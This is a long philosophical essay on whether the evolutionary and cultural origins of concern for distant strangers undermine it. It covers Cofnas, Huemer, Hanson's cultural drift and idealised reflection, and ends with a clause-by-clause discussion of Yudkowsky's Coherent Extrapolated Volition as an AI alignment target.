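Making a view more consistent does not necessarily bring it closer to the truth. Cofnas borrows an example from Kahane about a man with a compulsion to count every blade of grass in his garden. If someone points out that his garden is not special, he may decide that he ought to count all the grass in the world. His view is now more consistent but no better founded, because he had no reason to count grass in the first place. Similarly, if our sympathy for relatives and neighbours has nothing to do with moral truth, extending it to strangers does not change that.

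This example supports the grandmother much less than it seems to, because the wider compulsion is no worse founded than the narrower one. If Mira's concern for children abroad is like counting the grass in the next field, her grandmother's concern for the widow is like counting the grass in the garden. The grandmother surely believes the widow's hunger is a good reason to feed her. If it is, Mira extended a sound reason to other hungry people, and the comparison with counting grass fails.

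Cofnas admits that his history is speculative, as he thinks nearly all scientific explanations of moral beliefs are. He calls it a "how-possibly" explanation, and argues that a plausible one is enough to undermine belief in non-natural moral truths. Similarly, nobody is certain why some people have visions of the afterlife when they nearly die, but ordinary causes in the brain could produce them, so the visions alone are a poor reason to believe in heaven. The philosopher William FitzPatrick replies that preferring the simpler explanation begs the question, because moral realists think that the world contains more than that explanation allows. Cofnas answers that anyone who claims that such unusual truths exist needs evidence for them beyond the beliefs they are supposed to explain.

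Whoever wins that dispute, Cofnas's standard applies to both sides, because the evolutionary explanation of partiality is also a how-possibly explanation. Such explanations either discredit both universal benevolence and the grandmother's belief that she should put the widow first, or they discredit neither.

### Does convergence point to the truth?

Huemer defends realism by looking at history. He argues that societies around the world have moved towards liberalism, which he defines as a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless violence and coercion. He traces this shift on nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. These changes came much too quickly for genes to explain them. He also finds it hard to believe that separate cultural accidents pushed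 all nine issues in the same direction. If the issues were independent and each was equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine becoming more liberal would be 1 in 512.

His explanation is that liberalism is true and people gradually discover this. In any society, a few people see its moral errors slightly better than their neighbours do, but they rarely see very far. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century that Christians should tolerate other religions, but not atheists. Reformers tend to be thoughtful and influential, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. No individual needs exceptional insight, just as no single astronomer had to work out the history of the solar system.

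Huemer thinks the belief that members of one's own group matter more is the one with a suspicious origin. Groups that taught loyalty tended to outlast groups that didn't, so we would expect to find this belief whether or not it was true. He sees a weaker form of the same bias in people who think they should give to their own country's poor rather than to the world's poorest. If he is right, the grandmother's values are the ones that are an artefact of culture.

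Cofnas attributes the trend to people's self-interested resistance to bullies and to the sympathy that grows as societies become safer. In every nomadic hunter-gatherer society anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take orders from one another, so equality is not new where a majority can enforce it. Huemer reports that Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Cofnas replies that a fall in violence does not always reflect a change in values, since the American murder rate has roughly halved since the 1990s without Americans coming to disapprove of murder more strongly. He thinks natural selection explains sympathy without appealing to moral truths.

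Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, adds that the nine trends were not independent. Opponents of racism learned from opponents of slavery, colonies that won independence inspired others, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that had affected most of them. Societies also came to face similar problems as they industrialised. If all nine changes had one common cause, the chance of them all going the way they did would be one in two instead of one in 512. They must have been partly independent, so the true figure lies somewhere between, but the coincidence Huemer describes becomes much less improbable.

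Hopster also explains reversals more easily. Nazi Germany is hard to explain if people gradually discover moral truths, though Huemer can say that its leaders and supporters were unusually biased. Huemer also has to explain why people knew arguments against slavery long before they abolished it. Hopster cites research by Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a practical alternative. A moral realist can accept that economic change made the truth easier to act on. But if economic change, imitation and self-interest already explain the trend, we have little reason to add moral truths to the explanation.

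Suppose that members of a tribe respect one another's interests, come to think that there is no relevant difference between themselves and outsiders, and conclude that they should respect outsiders' interests too. Huemer thinks they could see that there is no relevant difference only through moral insight. Hopster thinks a desire for consistency is enough, because people who can't name a difference when challenged tend to give way. But he admits that they could also become consistent by caring less about their own tribe. To explain why concern usually widened, he cites the lessons of historical disasters and the entry of excluded groups into moral debate. Women and the descendants of slaves could join the debate in countries that had ignored them, so their entry, like protest, helps to explain equality at home better than it explains Mira's nets.

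The convergence is weakest on concern for foreigners. Cofnas finds strong agreement that people within a society should be equals, but much less agreement about outsiders. The hunter-gatherers who insisted on equality among themselves were often at war with neighbouring groups. So even if convergence reveals moral truth, it supports only a duty not to enslave or slaughter foreigners, not a duty to give their interests nearly as much weight as a neighbour's.

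### When self-interest is the truth

*From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan 2021) challenges Cofnas's assumption that people who follow their own interests are not tracking moral truth. Arvan accepts that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument for non-natural moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants. But in a tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes, moral truths are facts about how people can best achieve their own ends in the long run. The philosopher David Gauthier, for example, argued that people who compete for scarce goods do better if they accept shared rules, and that others will accept only rules that treat them fairly. If morality consists of such rules, then people who rebel against oppressors for selfish reasons are getting closer to moral truth, and Cofnas's history would support this kind of moral realism.

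Arvan adds that these theories can be tested against history, since they predict how societies become more liberal. If the predictions proved correct, that would be good evidence that fair rules serve people's interests. It would not show that rules are morally right because they serve people's interests, a claim that critics of Gauthier reject. Similarly, evidence that tyranny usually ends badly for tyrants would not show that this is why tyranny is wrong.

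The theory offers very little to distant strangers, who cannot revolt or strike against people in rich countries. Arvan himself notes that some kings and slaveholders may profit from injustice all their lives, which raises the question of whether moral rules apply to them. Someone in a rich country who ignores malaria abroad is in a similar position and runs even less risk.

Arvan includes people's sympathies among the ends it is rational for them to pursue. Mira already cares about children abroad, so she has a reason to buy nets that work. Her grandmother cares about them much less, so she has less reason to buy them. Because Mira's reason, on this view, depends on what she already cares about, a debunking argument doesn't undermine it, but she also can't use it to show that her grandmother overlooked something.

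### The same test for both women

To discredit Mira's concern without discrediting her own, the grandmother would have to show that Mira's has a *worse* origin. A little probability shows what this involves. Let p be the claim that a child abroad deserves much more weight than the grandmother gives. Suppose that Mira would otherwise think p as likely as not. She believes that she was four times as likely to feel as she did at the charity's film if p is true than if it is false, and that her experience of nursing foreign patients was twice as likely. If the two are independent, the odds in favour of p are

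1 × 4 × 2 = 8 to 1,

or about 89 per cent. When she learns that the film-makers could have made her cry for any cause, the 4 becomes 1. Her odds drop to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. By debunking the film, her grandmother has removed only what the film contributed.

The grandmother has to do the same with her own evidence. Her strong feeling that the widow comes first may seem to her to count heavily against p, but it should hardly change the odds, because kin selection, reciprocity and a childhood among people who relied on their neighbours would have given her that feeling whether or not p is true. Both women might then have to fall back on what they would have thought without these influences. It is not clear that they would have thought anything, since their upbringing presumably also affected how likely p seemed to them at the start. If every part of their moral outlook has an equally bad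 origin, they are in the same position as Kahane's cult members.

A belief can be universal because everyone has inherited the same bias. This weakens some people's view that a cultural origin is worse because cultures differ so much, whereas family feeling is found everywhere. Darwin thought that if people had grown up under the conditions of hive-bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and this belief would have been just as universal. People can at least revise their culture's beliefs when someone exposes a bad argument, which natural selection cannot do. Concern for strangers therefore has a better origin than family feeling to the extent that argument really did help to spread it, but not to the extent that it spread through conquest, fashion or sentimental films.

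The grandmother's rule that everyone should put their own people first also has a mixed origin. Moving from "my family matters to me" to "everyone may favour their family" takes the same kind of reasoning as moving from "my neighbour's hunger matters" to "anyone's hunger matters". If general arguments can support the grandmother's rule despite its roots in family feeling, they can also support Mira's concern despite its roots in sympathy.

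The view that strangers count for nothing probably has the worst origin, since it so often rested on profit and false beliefs, but neither Mira nor her grandmother holds it. The origins of their own views do little to show whether Mira's moderate concern or her grandmother's smaller one is right.

### If there is no truth to miss

Debunking arguments of this kind apply to beliefs about something independent of us. A thermometer, for example, is faulty if its reading has nothing to do with the temperature. For an antirealist like Street, moral truths depend on what people value, so there is no independent truth, comparable to the temperature, that either woman's values could fail to track.

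Kahane notes that once we give up realism, evolution no longer undermines the belief that suffering is bad, but it no longer undermines partiality either. He thinks strict impartiality then becomes very hard to defend, because most people's values are plainly partial and nothing beyond those values can override them. Singer once told him that he would be inclined to accept some form of antirealism if the evolutionary argument against realism proved irresistible. Kahane thinks Singer might then have to give up universal benevolence. Mira need not give up anything, since she gives strangers some weight but not equal weight, and her sympathy for them is as much a part of her values as her love for her daughter.

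An antirealist can still object to some origins. If Mira gave more weight to children abroad only because a liar had told her that they suffer more from malaria than village children do, her concern would rest on a false belief about the world, where there are independent truths even if there are none about value. People also have standards for how they want to acquire their values. Mira may hate the idea that advertisers can decide what she cares about. If she found out that the charity's film had influenced her in that way, she would have a reason of her own to reflect on whether she still endorsed her concern.

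To have such a reason, she would need to learn something about how her values formed that she herself objects to. It isn't enough that they depend on where she grew up, because everyone's values do, and so do the standards by which people judge them. The same goes for her grandmother. Suppose the village landowner had encouraged everyone to believe they must support their own widows first, because it saved him from contributing. If the grandmother learned this, she might decide he had used her. She could still think the widow needed the money, and she might wonder for the first time why she had never sent any abroad.

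## The argument that unselected cultural change is harmful

If the village landowner had shaped the grandmother's values for his own benefit, she would have a reason to doubt them. The economist Robin Hanson is more interested in whether a society can survive holding its values than in whether those values are true. He thinks that rich societies have been changing their deepest values for more than a century, with few ways to tell when a change is a mistake. He expects these societies to decline eventually, much as the Roman Empire did.

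Hanson calls this process *cultural drift*. In a 2024 interview (The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*), he distinguishes it from two other kinds of change. People sometimes change because evolution long ago equipped them to react to new circumstances, such as living in a crowd, and habits sometimes spread because cultures that have them do better than their rivals. Hanson calls any other change drift, and sees no particular reason to expect it to help a culture survive. Cultural drift differs from value drift, which is change without better information or reasons. If a sound argument persuaded a whole country to stop having children, its values would have been corrected, but Hanson would still call the change cultural drift.

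### How cultures used to stay on course

The argument begins with the difference between habits that people can vary on their own and norms that a whole society has to share. A farmer can try a new plough, and the neighbours can copy it if it works, but nobody can try out a new marriage law alone. Hanson concludes that shared norms improve mainly when societies with different norms compete. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview, he compares shared norms to company cultures. An employee can't ignore the firm's rules on paperwork, so a bad rule may last until better-run firms drive the company out of business. He adds that industries with many small firms innovate more overall than those with a few big ones.

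According to Hanson, the world in 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people living close to starvation. If a culture adopted a harmful custom, famine or war soon weakened that culture and its neighbours absorbed it. Customs changed slowly, and so did the conditions they had to suit, since the world economy took about a thousand years to double.

Governments then turned these peasants into one or two hundred nations, and over the last century the elites of those nations have become so alike that Hanson calls them a monoculture. Cultures that are rich, healthy and at peace rarely die. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and since about 1900 artists, students and political activists have tried to change their culture on purpose. Hanson thinks they choose their causes for reasons that have little to do with whether their society will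 last.

A simple model shows how these changes combine. Suppose that in each generation a fraction u of healthy cultures adopts a harmful norm, and a fraction s of the cultures with that norm gives way to healthy neighbours. The share of cultures with the harmful norm settles at

u / (u + s).

If u is 1 per cent and s is 50 per cent, only about 2 per cent of cultures have the harmful norm at any time. If u rises to 10 per cent and s falls to 2 per cent, 83 per cent have it. In a world with a single culture, there are no neighbours to take over, so s is zero and the culture eventually adopts the norm and keeps it.

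The model is built on the assumption that the changes are harmful. Hanson expects this because a working society depends on many things fitting together, so there are more ways to damage it than to improve it. But he told The Jim Rutt Show that he has little confidence either way about any one change, and only guesses that a thousand of them together are bad. Suppose each of 1,000 independent changes has a 55 per cent chance of making a society less able to survive. There is then about a 99.9 per cent chance that most of them do so, but still only a 55 per cent chance that any particular one does. Even if Hanson is right about modern culture as a whole, Mira learns almost nothing from this about whether her concern for strangers is one of the harmful changes.

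### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main example is fertility. People have fewer children partly because of shared norms, such as starting later and giving each child a great deal of attention. He found it suspicious that about half a dozen cultural trends all push birth rates down. He expects the population to shrink, then the economy, and then the rate of innovation.

The Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, double in number about every twenty years. There are about 400,000 Amish now, and at that rate there would be 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. Hanson says such groups keep their promises and help their neighbours, but he thinks a world run by them would lose much of what he values, above all open inquiry.

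In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer doubts that anyone can forecast such trends two hundred years ahead. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, says that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation depend less on population size. Boyd said he would worry more if there were only 100,000 people left. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, though he accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing if it came before the decline had gone too far.

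Several trends point the same way, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Testing Moral Progress*, a reply to Huemer, Hanson himself argues that rising wealth changes many values at once. He notes that rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, although rich people within a society have about as many as everyone else. Wealth could therefore have lowered birth rates in many countries even if cultural evolution were working as well as ever. Fertility is still his best example, because a society that doesn't replace its members can't last unless outsiders join it.

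### Selection without famine

Norms can disappear without anybody dying. Governments almost everywhere abolished slavery, and most slaveholders lived on and had grandchildren. Harmful norms may still disappear if countries copy successful rivals and migrants move to places where life is better.

Hanson accepts that imitation has been important, and thinks liberal values spread because the most successful societies were liberal and others feared being left behind. But it is hard to tell which features made a society successful. His interviewer suggests that countries copied so much from Britain in the nineteenth century that people all over the world now wear suits, play golf and keep lawns. Concern for distant strangers could have helped the imitated countries succeed, or others could have copied it even though it contributed nothing to that success.

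Hanson doesn't count a norm's spread as success. In *On Evolved Values* he imagines someone whose actions make the colour purple more popular. If the habits and institutions that promote purple are dying out, its popularity will eventually decline too. Similarly, a charity could win donors in every country for fifty years while the societies that produce such donors shrink.

Migration could sustain a society whose birth rate is below replacement. The interviewer points out that European cities lasted for hundreds of years even though, until the nineteenth century, more people died in them than were born there. If a city's residents replace only three quarters of themselves in each generation, newcomers can make up the other quarter. Perhaps modern societies can maintain their populations in the same way by taking in the children of more fertile groups. Hanson replies that this works only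 while there is a large, attractive culture to join. Once it has shrunk, people who leave the Amish will have no such culture to join.

A more radical objection is that moral changes have always been subject to selection. According to the forum essay *Value evolution*, people adopted each moral advance when it became economically advantageous to those in power. Sauer also attributes many modern moral changes to cultural evolution, but considers them real improvements. If either view is right, activists may succeed mainly when the change they want is already advantageous. Britain's long and expensive campaign against the slave trade is hard to explain this way. A change can also profit the people in power for a generation and still weaken their society in the long run.

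### Does caring about strangers weaken a society?

Hanson usually writes about marriage, parenting, work and regulation, and rarely about anything like malaria nets. He comes close to Mira's case in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), where he argues that people who feel rich and safe return to the habits of ancient foraging bands, whose members settled problems by talking as equals. Modern elites often treat the whole world as their band because they travel, trade and talk across borders.

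To test the broader theory, he asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and judge whether each change was towards the ways of foragers or farmers. Of the changes they could classify, 89 per cent went towards foragers in the last century, compared with 37 per cent between 1400 and 1726. This is weak evidence because the same models chose and scored the changes, and the test did not assess whether the changes were harmful.

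The theory also fits awkwardly with Hanson's definition of drift. If people evolved to become more open when they feel safe, then growing concern for strangers is partly an evolved response. Hanson could answer that a response that suited a small band may be dangerous in a world of eight billion. In *Staying Like Foragers* he blames these elites for too much regulation and for changing core values too fast. He doesn't argue there that caring about people overseas is itself harmful, so applying his argument to Mira goes further than he does.

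One obstacle to taking that step is that people don't have to share this value as they must share a marriage law. Mira buys nets and her grandmother didn't, and neither needed the village's permission. People in the same country differ widely in how they treat strangers, so selection can still act on these differences, provided that children tend to inherit their parents' attitudes. Hanson's argument applies better to rules that whole countries share, such as the ban on slave trading. If he is right, nobody can be sure that the ban helps societies to last, because no society is free to try the alternative, though few people would consider this uncertainty a reason to allow slave trading.

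If concern for strangers does harm a society, the money spent on aid is unlikely to be the cause. If every year rich countries instead invested the 0.26 per cent of national income that they now give in aid, and earned a 10 per cent return, their economies would grow about 0.026 percentage points faster a year and would be less than 3 per cent richer after a century. The harm would have to come from something else. For example, people who care about the whole world might be less willing to fight for their own country, or might have fewer children because they put their energy into distant causes.

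Researchers could look for the second effect by following people of the same religion, education and income who differ in how they treat foreigners. If the more universalist people had fewer children, and didn't make up for it by winning over other people's children, that would be evidence of harm. If countries that adopted wide concern regularly lost people, wealth or wars to similar countries that had not, that would also count against it.

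The benefits might come through trade, trust or peace. Enke, one of the economists behind the global survey, links universalism to how much people gain from dealing with strangers rather than with those close to them. A child with malaria has nothing to trade, but people who get used to treating strangers fairly in business may not ask what each one can offer. Mira's nets would then be a small expense of a habit that is profitable overall. To show this, researchers would need to find that places that became more universalist went on to gain more trade, have fewer wars or attract more migrants than similar places. The order matters because trade and safety may also have made people universalist.

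The evidence so far doesn't favour either side. Concern for foreigners is no stronger in rich countries than in poor ones, so it isn't clearly linked to economic success or failure. Britain remained a leading power throughout its long and expensive campaign against the slave trade, so concern for strangers need not ruin a country, but this is a single case.

### Why survival should matter

Even if the evidence showed that societies which care about distant strangers tend to die out, it isn't obvious why Mira should mind. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace modern liberal societies, selection is working as it always has. We might still complain about losing things we love, but that complaint doesn't need a theory of cultural evolution.

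In the discussion, a commenter who is evidently Hanson accepts that the worry comes from inside our culture. He says we value things that would be lost if very different cultures replaced ours, just as Romans who loved their culture had reason to prevent its fall, and he offers the theory as a warning of that danger. Hanson argues similarly in *On Evolved Values* that people may decide not to care about evolutionary success, but they must then accept that people like them will make up a shrinking share of the future.

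He applies this to altruism, asking whether civilisation is better off with more good deeds now if that means fewer later. That depends on how far ahead we look. A community of 1,000 donors might give so much that its numbers fall by a tenth each generation, while another 1,000 donors each give half as much and keep their numbers steady. The shrinking community will have given more in total until the seventeenth generation, about four hundred years later. If malaria has disappeared by then, the shrinking community will have helped children more. If the need never ends, the stable one eventually does more good.

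Hanson suggests that people choose the few things they care about most and combine them with habits that help a society last, rather than give up everything that fails to spread. His interviewer worries that the argument is circular, since it tells us to save our values from selection while blaming the danger on our resistance to selection. Hanson's suggestion partly answers this. Concern for strangers may be easier than open inquiry to combine with habits that help a society last. Early Christianity told people to love strangers, and Hanson says its followers doubled in number every twenty years for three centuries. If Mira's uncle had seven children and taught them all to support the hospital overseas, his concern might outlast hers.

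Even so, a value's survival doesn't show that it is right. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, have dwindled to a handful of members. They also gave women an equal part in leading their communities in the eighteenth century, and their decline is no evidence that this was wrong. A practice can also help a society last and still be terrible. For example, Hanson's list of possible cures for low fertility includes for-profit orphanages that could sell the children when they turned eighteen, and he is probably right that these would produce a lot of children.

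Selection can produce a value that isn't about survival. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that parents would go on loving their children if the children somehow gave up their genomes. Natural selection may explain why parents love their children, but parents don't love them as a way of spreading genes. If Mira learned that families like hers were dying out, she might have another child or spend more time teaching her daughter why she buys nets, but she would not have learned that a child abroad matters any less.

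## What idealised reflection would do with concern for strangers

Mira could know where her concern came from and whether it helps her society last, and still not know whether to keep it. She could instead ask what she would care about if she knew more, reasoned better and had longer to think. Philosophers have proposed several versions of this test, which treat concern for strangers quite differently.

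### Making principles and cases fit

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls describes a method he calls *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until her principles and judgements all fit together.

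Suppose Mira believes three things:

- She must save a child drowning in front of her, even if it ruins her coat.
- She may buy a new coat, even if the same money would certainly save a child abroad.
- Nothing morally important distinguishes the two cases.

These beliefs can't all be true. If she decides that she may not buy the coat, her concern for strangers widens. If she finds a relevant difference between the cases, such as Miller's face-to-face encounter, her concern stays the same. She could also make her beliefs just as consistent by deciding that she need not save the drowning child. But hardly anyone will accept that, so the method tends to widen people's concern unless they find a difference that they really believe matters.

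Mira's grandmother is most certain that the widow comes first. She might settle on the principle that people should help strangers in an emergency once everyone at home has what they need. Her beliefs would then fit together as well as Mira's do. Rawls declined even to ask whether different people would reach the same equilibrium.

Norman Daniels argued in 1979 that people should also make their moral beliefs fit their general theories, for example about what persons are, how societies work and what morality is for. Otherwise they may only be making their prejudices consistent. To reach this *wide* reflective equilibrium, Mira would have to consider that a charity's film first moved her, and her grandmother would have to consider that evolution favoured love of family. They would also have to consider the harm their views might do. If Mira came to believe that villages fall apart when people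 stop supporting their own widows, she might decide to give strangers less weight.

### Advisers who know more

Other philosophers appeal to an imagined judge. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines everyone's experience, is calm and consistent, and has no special interest in any particular person. Such an observer wouldn't favour Mira's daughter, but the grandmother could fairly reply that Firth's definition assumes the impartiality she disputes. The test doesn't even guarantee equal concern, since someone without children can still approve of parents who put their own first.

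Richard Brandt's 1979 test lets people keep their attachments. He called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, which meant confronting the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Mira would repeatedly picture a child with malaria, the widow's cold kitchen and the room where the charity edited its film. Brandt was suspicious of desires that a culture instils artificially and that real experience would not have produced. This could count against concern that came only from the film, but much less against concern that came from nursing foreign patients. A desire might also survive just because it is hard to change. The grandmother learned to put the village first before she could read, and she might go on feeling that way whatever facts she confronted.

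In a 1986 paper, Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. A Mira who understood everything about malaria might give away most of her own income but want the real Mira to give only a tenth, because she foresaw that the real Mira would otherwise burn out and stop giving by Christmas. Railton used this test for what is good for a person. For what is morally right, he asked what people would rationally approve of if everyone's interests counted equally. This second test assumes that strangers count equally before anyone has learned anything about them.

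All of these advisers have more facts and a more vivid imagination than real people, and both usually widen concern. The grandmother would see the children abroad as clearly as she sees the widow next door. But she would also learn facts that could narrow her concern, such as what the widow would go without. Seeing more suffering also doesn't always make people care more, because sympathy hurts, as Byrnes points out, and people often escape it by looking away. We could stipulate that an ideal adviser never looks away, but that would give the adviser a particular character as well as more knowledge.

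### The same steps in a different order

Real people can't consider everything at once, and the order in which they consider things may affect the values they end up with. In a toy example with invented numbers, an imagined person gives strangers a weight of 0.2. In step A, she pictures strangers' lives vividly, and her new weight is the average of her old one and 1. In step B, she thinks about where her concern came from and what those close to her lose because of it, and she halves the weight she gives strangers.

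If she takes step A first, the weight she gives strangers rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3. If she takes step B first, it falls to 0.1 and then rises to 0.55. She considers the same things either way, but ends up giving strangers nearly twice as much weight when she starts with B.

If she kept alternating between the two steps, the weight would soon be about 2/3 after each step A and 1/3 after each step B, whatever it was at the start. (If w is the settled weight after step B, then w = ½ × ½(w + 1), so w = 1/3.) Each round divides the effect of the starting point by four. Mira, who starts at 0.02, and her grandmother, who starts at 0.002, would be at about 0.314 and 0.313 after taking A and then B twice. Long reflection could therefore free both women from the culture they grew up in, but the answer would still depend on which step they happened to take last.

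Smaller steps make the order less important. If step A moved her only 1 per cent of the way towards 1 and step B took off 1 per cent, she would end up between 0.497 and 0.503 whichever came last. But the result would still depend on how strongly each consideration moved her. If step A moved her 3 per cent of the way instead, she would settle near 0.75.

Order wouldn't matter if both steps only supplied facts, because someone who combines evidence properly reaches the same conclusion whatever order it arrives in. It matters in the example because each step acts on the weight itself. Much of what changes people's values is probably like this. A year in a refugee camp at twenty can affect how someone responds to everything that happens to them later.

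### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

These methods mostly describe one person's reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposed a version for everyone alive. A future AI far more capable than people would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on those wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or replace. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of his proposal, treats it as much too hard for the first such AI anyone builds.

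Yudkowsky's definition has several conditions, and each could affect concern for strangers. The AI considers what we would want if we *knew more*. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred wants box B. Similarly, the grandmother would learn how much good her coins could do abroad. If we *thought faster*, we would also reason better, and she might notice that she expects rich foreigners to feed her village in a famine.

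The AI then considers what we would want if we *were more the people we wished we were*. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. This clause would strengthen Mira's concern for strangers if she wishes she cared about them more, and weaken it if she wishes she were a more devoted neighbour. Yudkowsky suspects that most people would like to be better than they are, though he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless.

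The clause *had grown up farther together* may help strangers the most. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model how people would influence one another, not just what each would decide alone, partly to capture the social forces that make people nicer. The grandmother would have spent years with mothers from the famine region and would have had to explain to them why the widow came first. If Singer is right that people widen their concern when they have to justify themselves to outsiders, these conversations would widen hers. But social influence also spreads fashions and feuds. Yudkowsky says the process might exclude some social influences as not worth extrapolating, but it would need a standard for telling good influences from bad ones.

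People also get a say in what the AI extrapolates, because their wishes are to be *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated*. Mira could therefore ask the AI to ignore the film's effect on her, and her grandmother could ask it to ignore her old grudge against the missionaries who collected for the famine. A related clause about interpretation allows the process to rewrite its own rules.

Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation of someone's values short if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained, medium if they would agree only after long education and argument, and long if their present self would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people should use only the short kind on each other, because they are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Mira took her grandmother's coins and sent them abroad because she thought a wiser grandmother would have wanted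 it, her grandmother would be right to call it theft.

Finally, the AI acts only where people's wishes *cohere rather than interfere*. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which would favour protecting strangers from slavery or massacre over making everyone share their income with them. He then decided to leave such rules out of the starting design, because a need for compromise could stop the process from improving itself. Where people can't agree, the AI should leave them alone. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want an AI not to destroy them, but people will never agree on pizza toppings.

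Yudkowsky knew that the order of the steps might matter. If one order produced no agreement, he would let the builders try another, as long as they tried only a few and did not force an answer. That would help if only one order led people to agree, but not in the toy example, where everyone could agree on 0.3 after one order and on 0.55 after the other.

### Whose wishes count

Mira's own feelings about children abroad matter less to this process than one might expect, because it counts the wishes of their parents too. Yudkowsky would include every living human. Imagine a world of ten villages of equal size, each of which gives itself a weight of 1 and gives every other village the same smaller weight. As a crude stand-in for CEV, we can add up the weight that a village receives from everyone whose wishes count, itself included:

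| Weight each village gives each of the others | Any village, if all ten count | An included village, if only eight count | An excluded village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (grandmother) | 1.018 | 1.014 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 (Mira) | 1.18 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| 1 (impartial) | 10 | 8 | 8 |

If all ten villages count, each gets the same total weight, even when people care very little about strangers. Parents in a malarial village want their children to live as much as Mira wants her daughter to, and those wishes protect the children. If the builders leave out two villages, those two depend entirely on the concern of the other eight. An included village then counts about 63 times as much as an excluded one under the grandmother's weights, and about seven times as much under Mira's.

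CEV could therefore protect distant people whatever reflection did to Mira's feelings about them. But Yudkowsky built wide concern into CEV when he chose whose wishes to count, much as Firth built impartiality into his observer, so this protection isn't evidence that wide concern is right. Yudkowsky himself says that handing decisions to humanity is still a choice.

He gives several reasons for extrapolating everyone. The programmers are ordinary people and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. They may also be badly wrong about morality, and even the wisest people might not be good enough, so he would rather include everyone than pick leaders. He also wants to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI. To test this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes, and who ask what advice they would give an atheist American building the same machine.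 Telling the American to follow the Qur'an would be useless, since he would refuse. Their best advice is to include the whole world, and they then have reason to follow it themselves.

Arbital adds that all living people form a simple group that rivals could settle on. This group would leave out the dead, who cannot protest, and animals, whom living people can protect if they care about them on reflection. It would include small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, because they will have to live in whatever future results, their relatives might object if they were left out, and ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead.

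A commenter on that page doubts that the line is so obvious. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and someone old-fashioned might want to count everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators involved, which is an odd way to avoid conflict with them. This objection matters for distant strangers because a poor family in a malarial village can't threaten an AI project. If the builders wanted only to prevent a fight, they could safely leave that family out. Their reason for including the family would have to be fairness, which will persuade only people who already care a little about strangers.

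In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret thinks that CEV would protect animals and possible digital minds only as far as humans came to care about them. Everyone else would be in the same position if the AI extrapolated only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive whose company built it. Moret would instead include the wishes of all sentient beings. Moret also argues that we can't leave this choice to the AI, because someone has to decide whose wishes it consults before it can consult them.

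### Hatred, selfishness and threats

Counting everyone's wishes protects strangers only if hostile wishes don't add up too. Yudkowsky hopes that they will mostly cancel out. Indians who hate Pakistan oppose Pakistanis who hate India, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This works when hatred is spread evenly. If the ten villages stand in a circle and each gives the next a weight of −0.5, every village still has the same positive total. But if nine villages all give −0.5 to the tenth, its total is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. A minority that everyone else despises would be protected only if the others, like Fred, would disown their hatred on reflection.

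Selfishness is a problem too. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would turn out to be nice. The rest might vote to stop counting the wishes of that 20 per cent, or to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He accepts that CEV could produce such a result and refuses to rule it out in advance, because he thinks programmers who adjust the outcome until they like it are in effect taking over the world. He would allow at most an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and can only approve or reject it.

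Arbital proposes a more elaborate check, in which the project's contributors, with their own wishes extrapolated, would vote on the result. If they rejected it, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down. Mira's grandmother would probably pass the filter in the second attempt, but someone who cared nothing for strangers would not. That attempt therefore makes a little concern for others a condition of having one's wishes counted.

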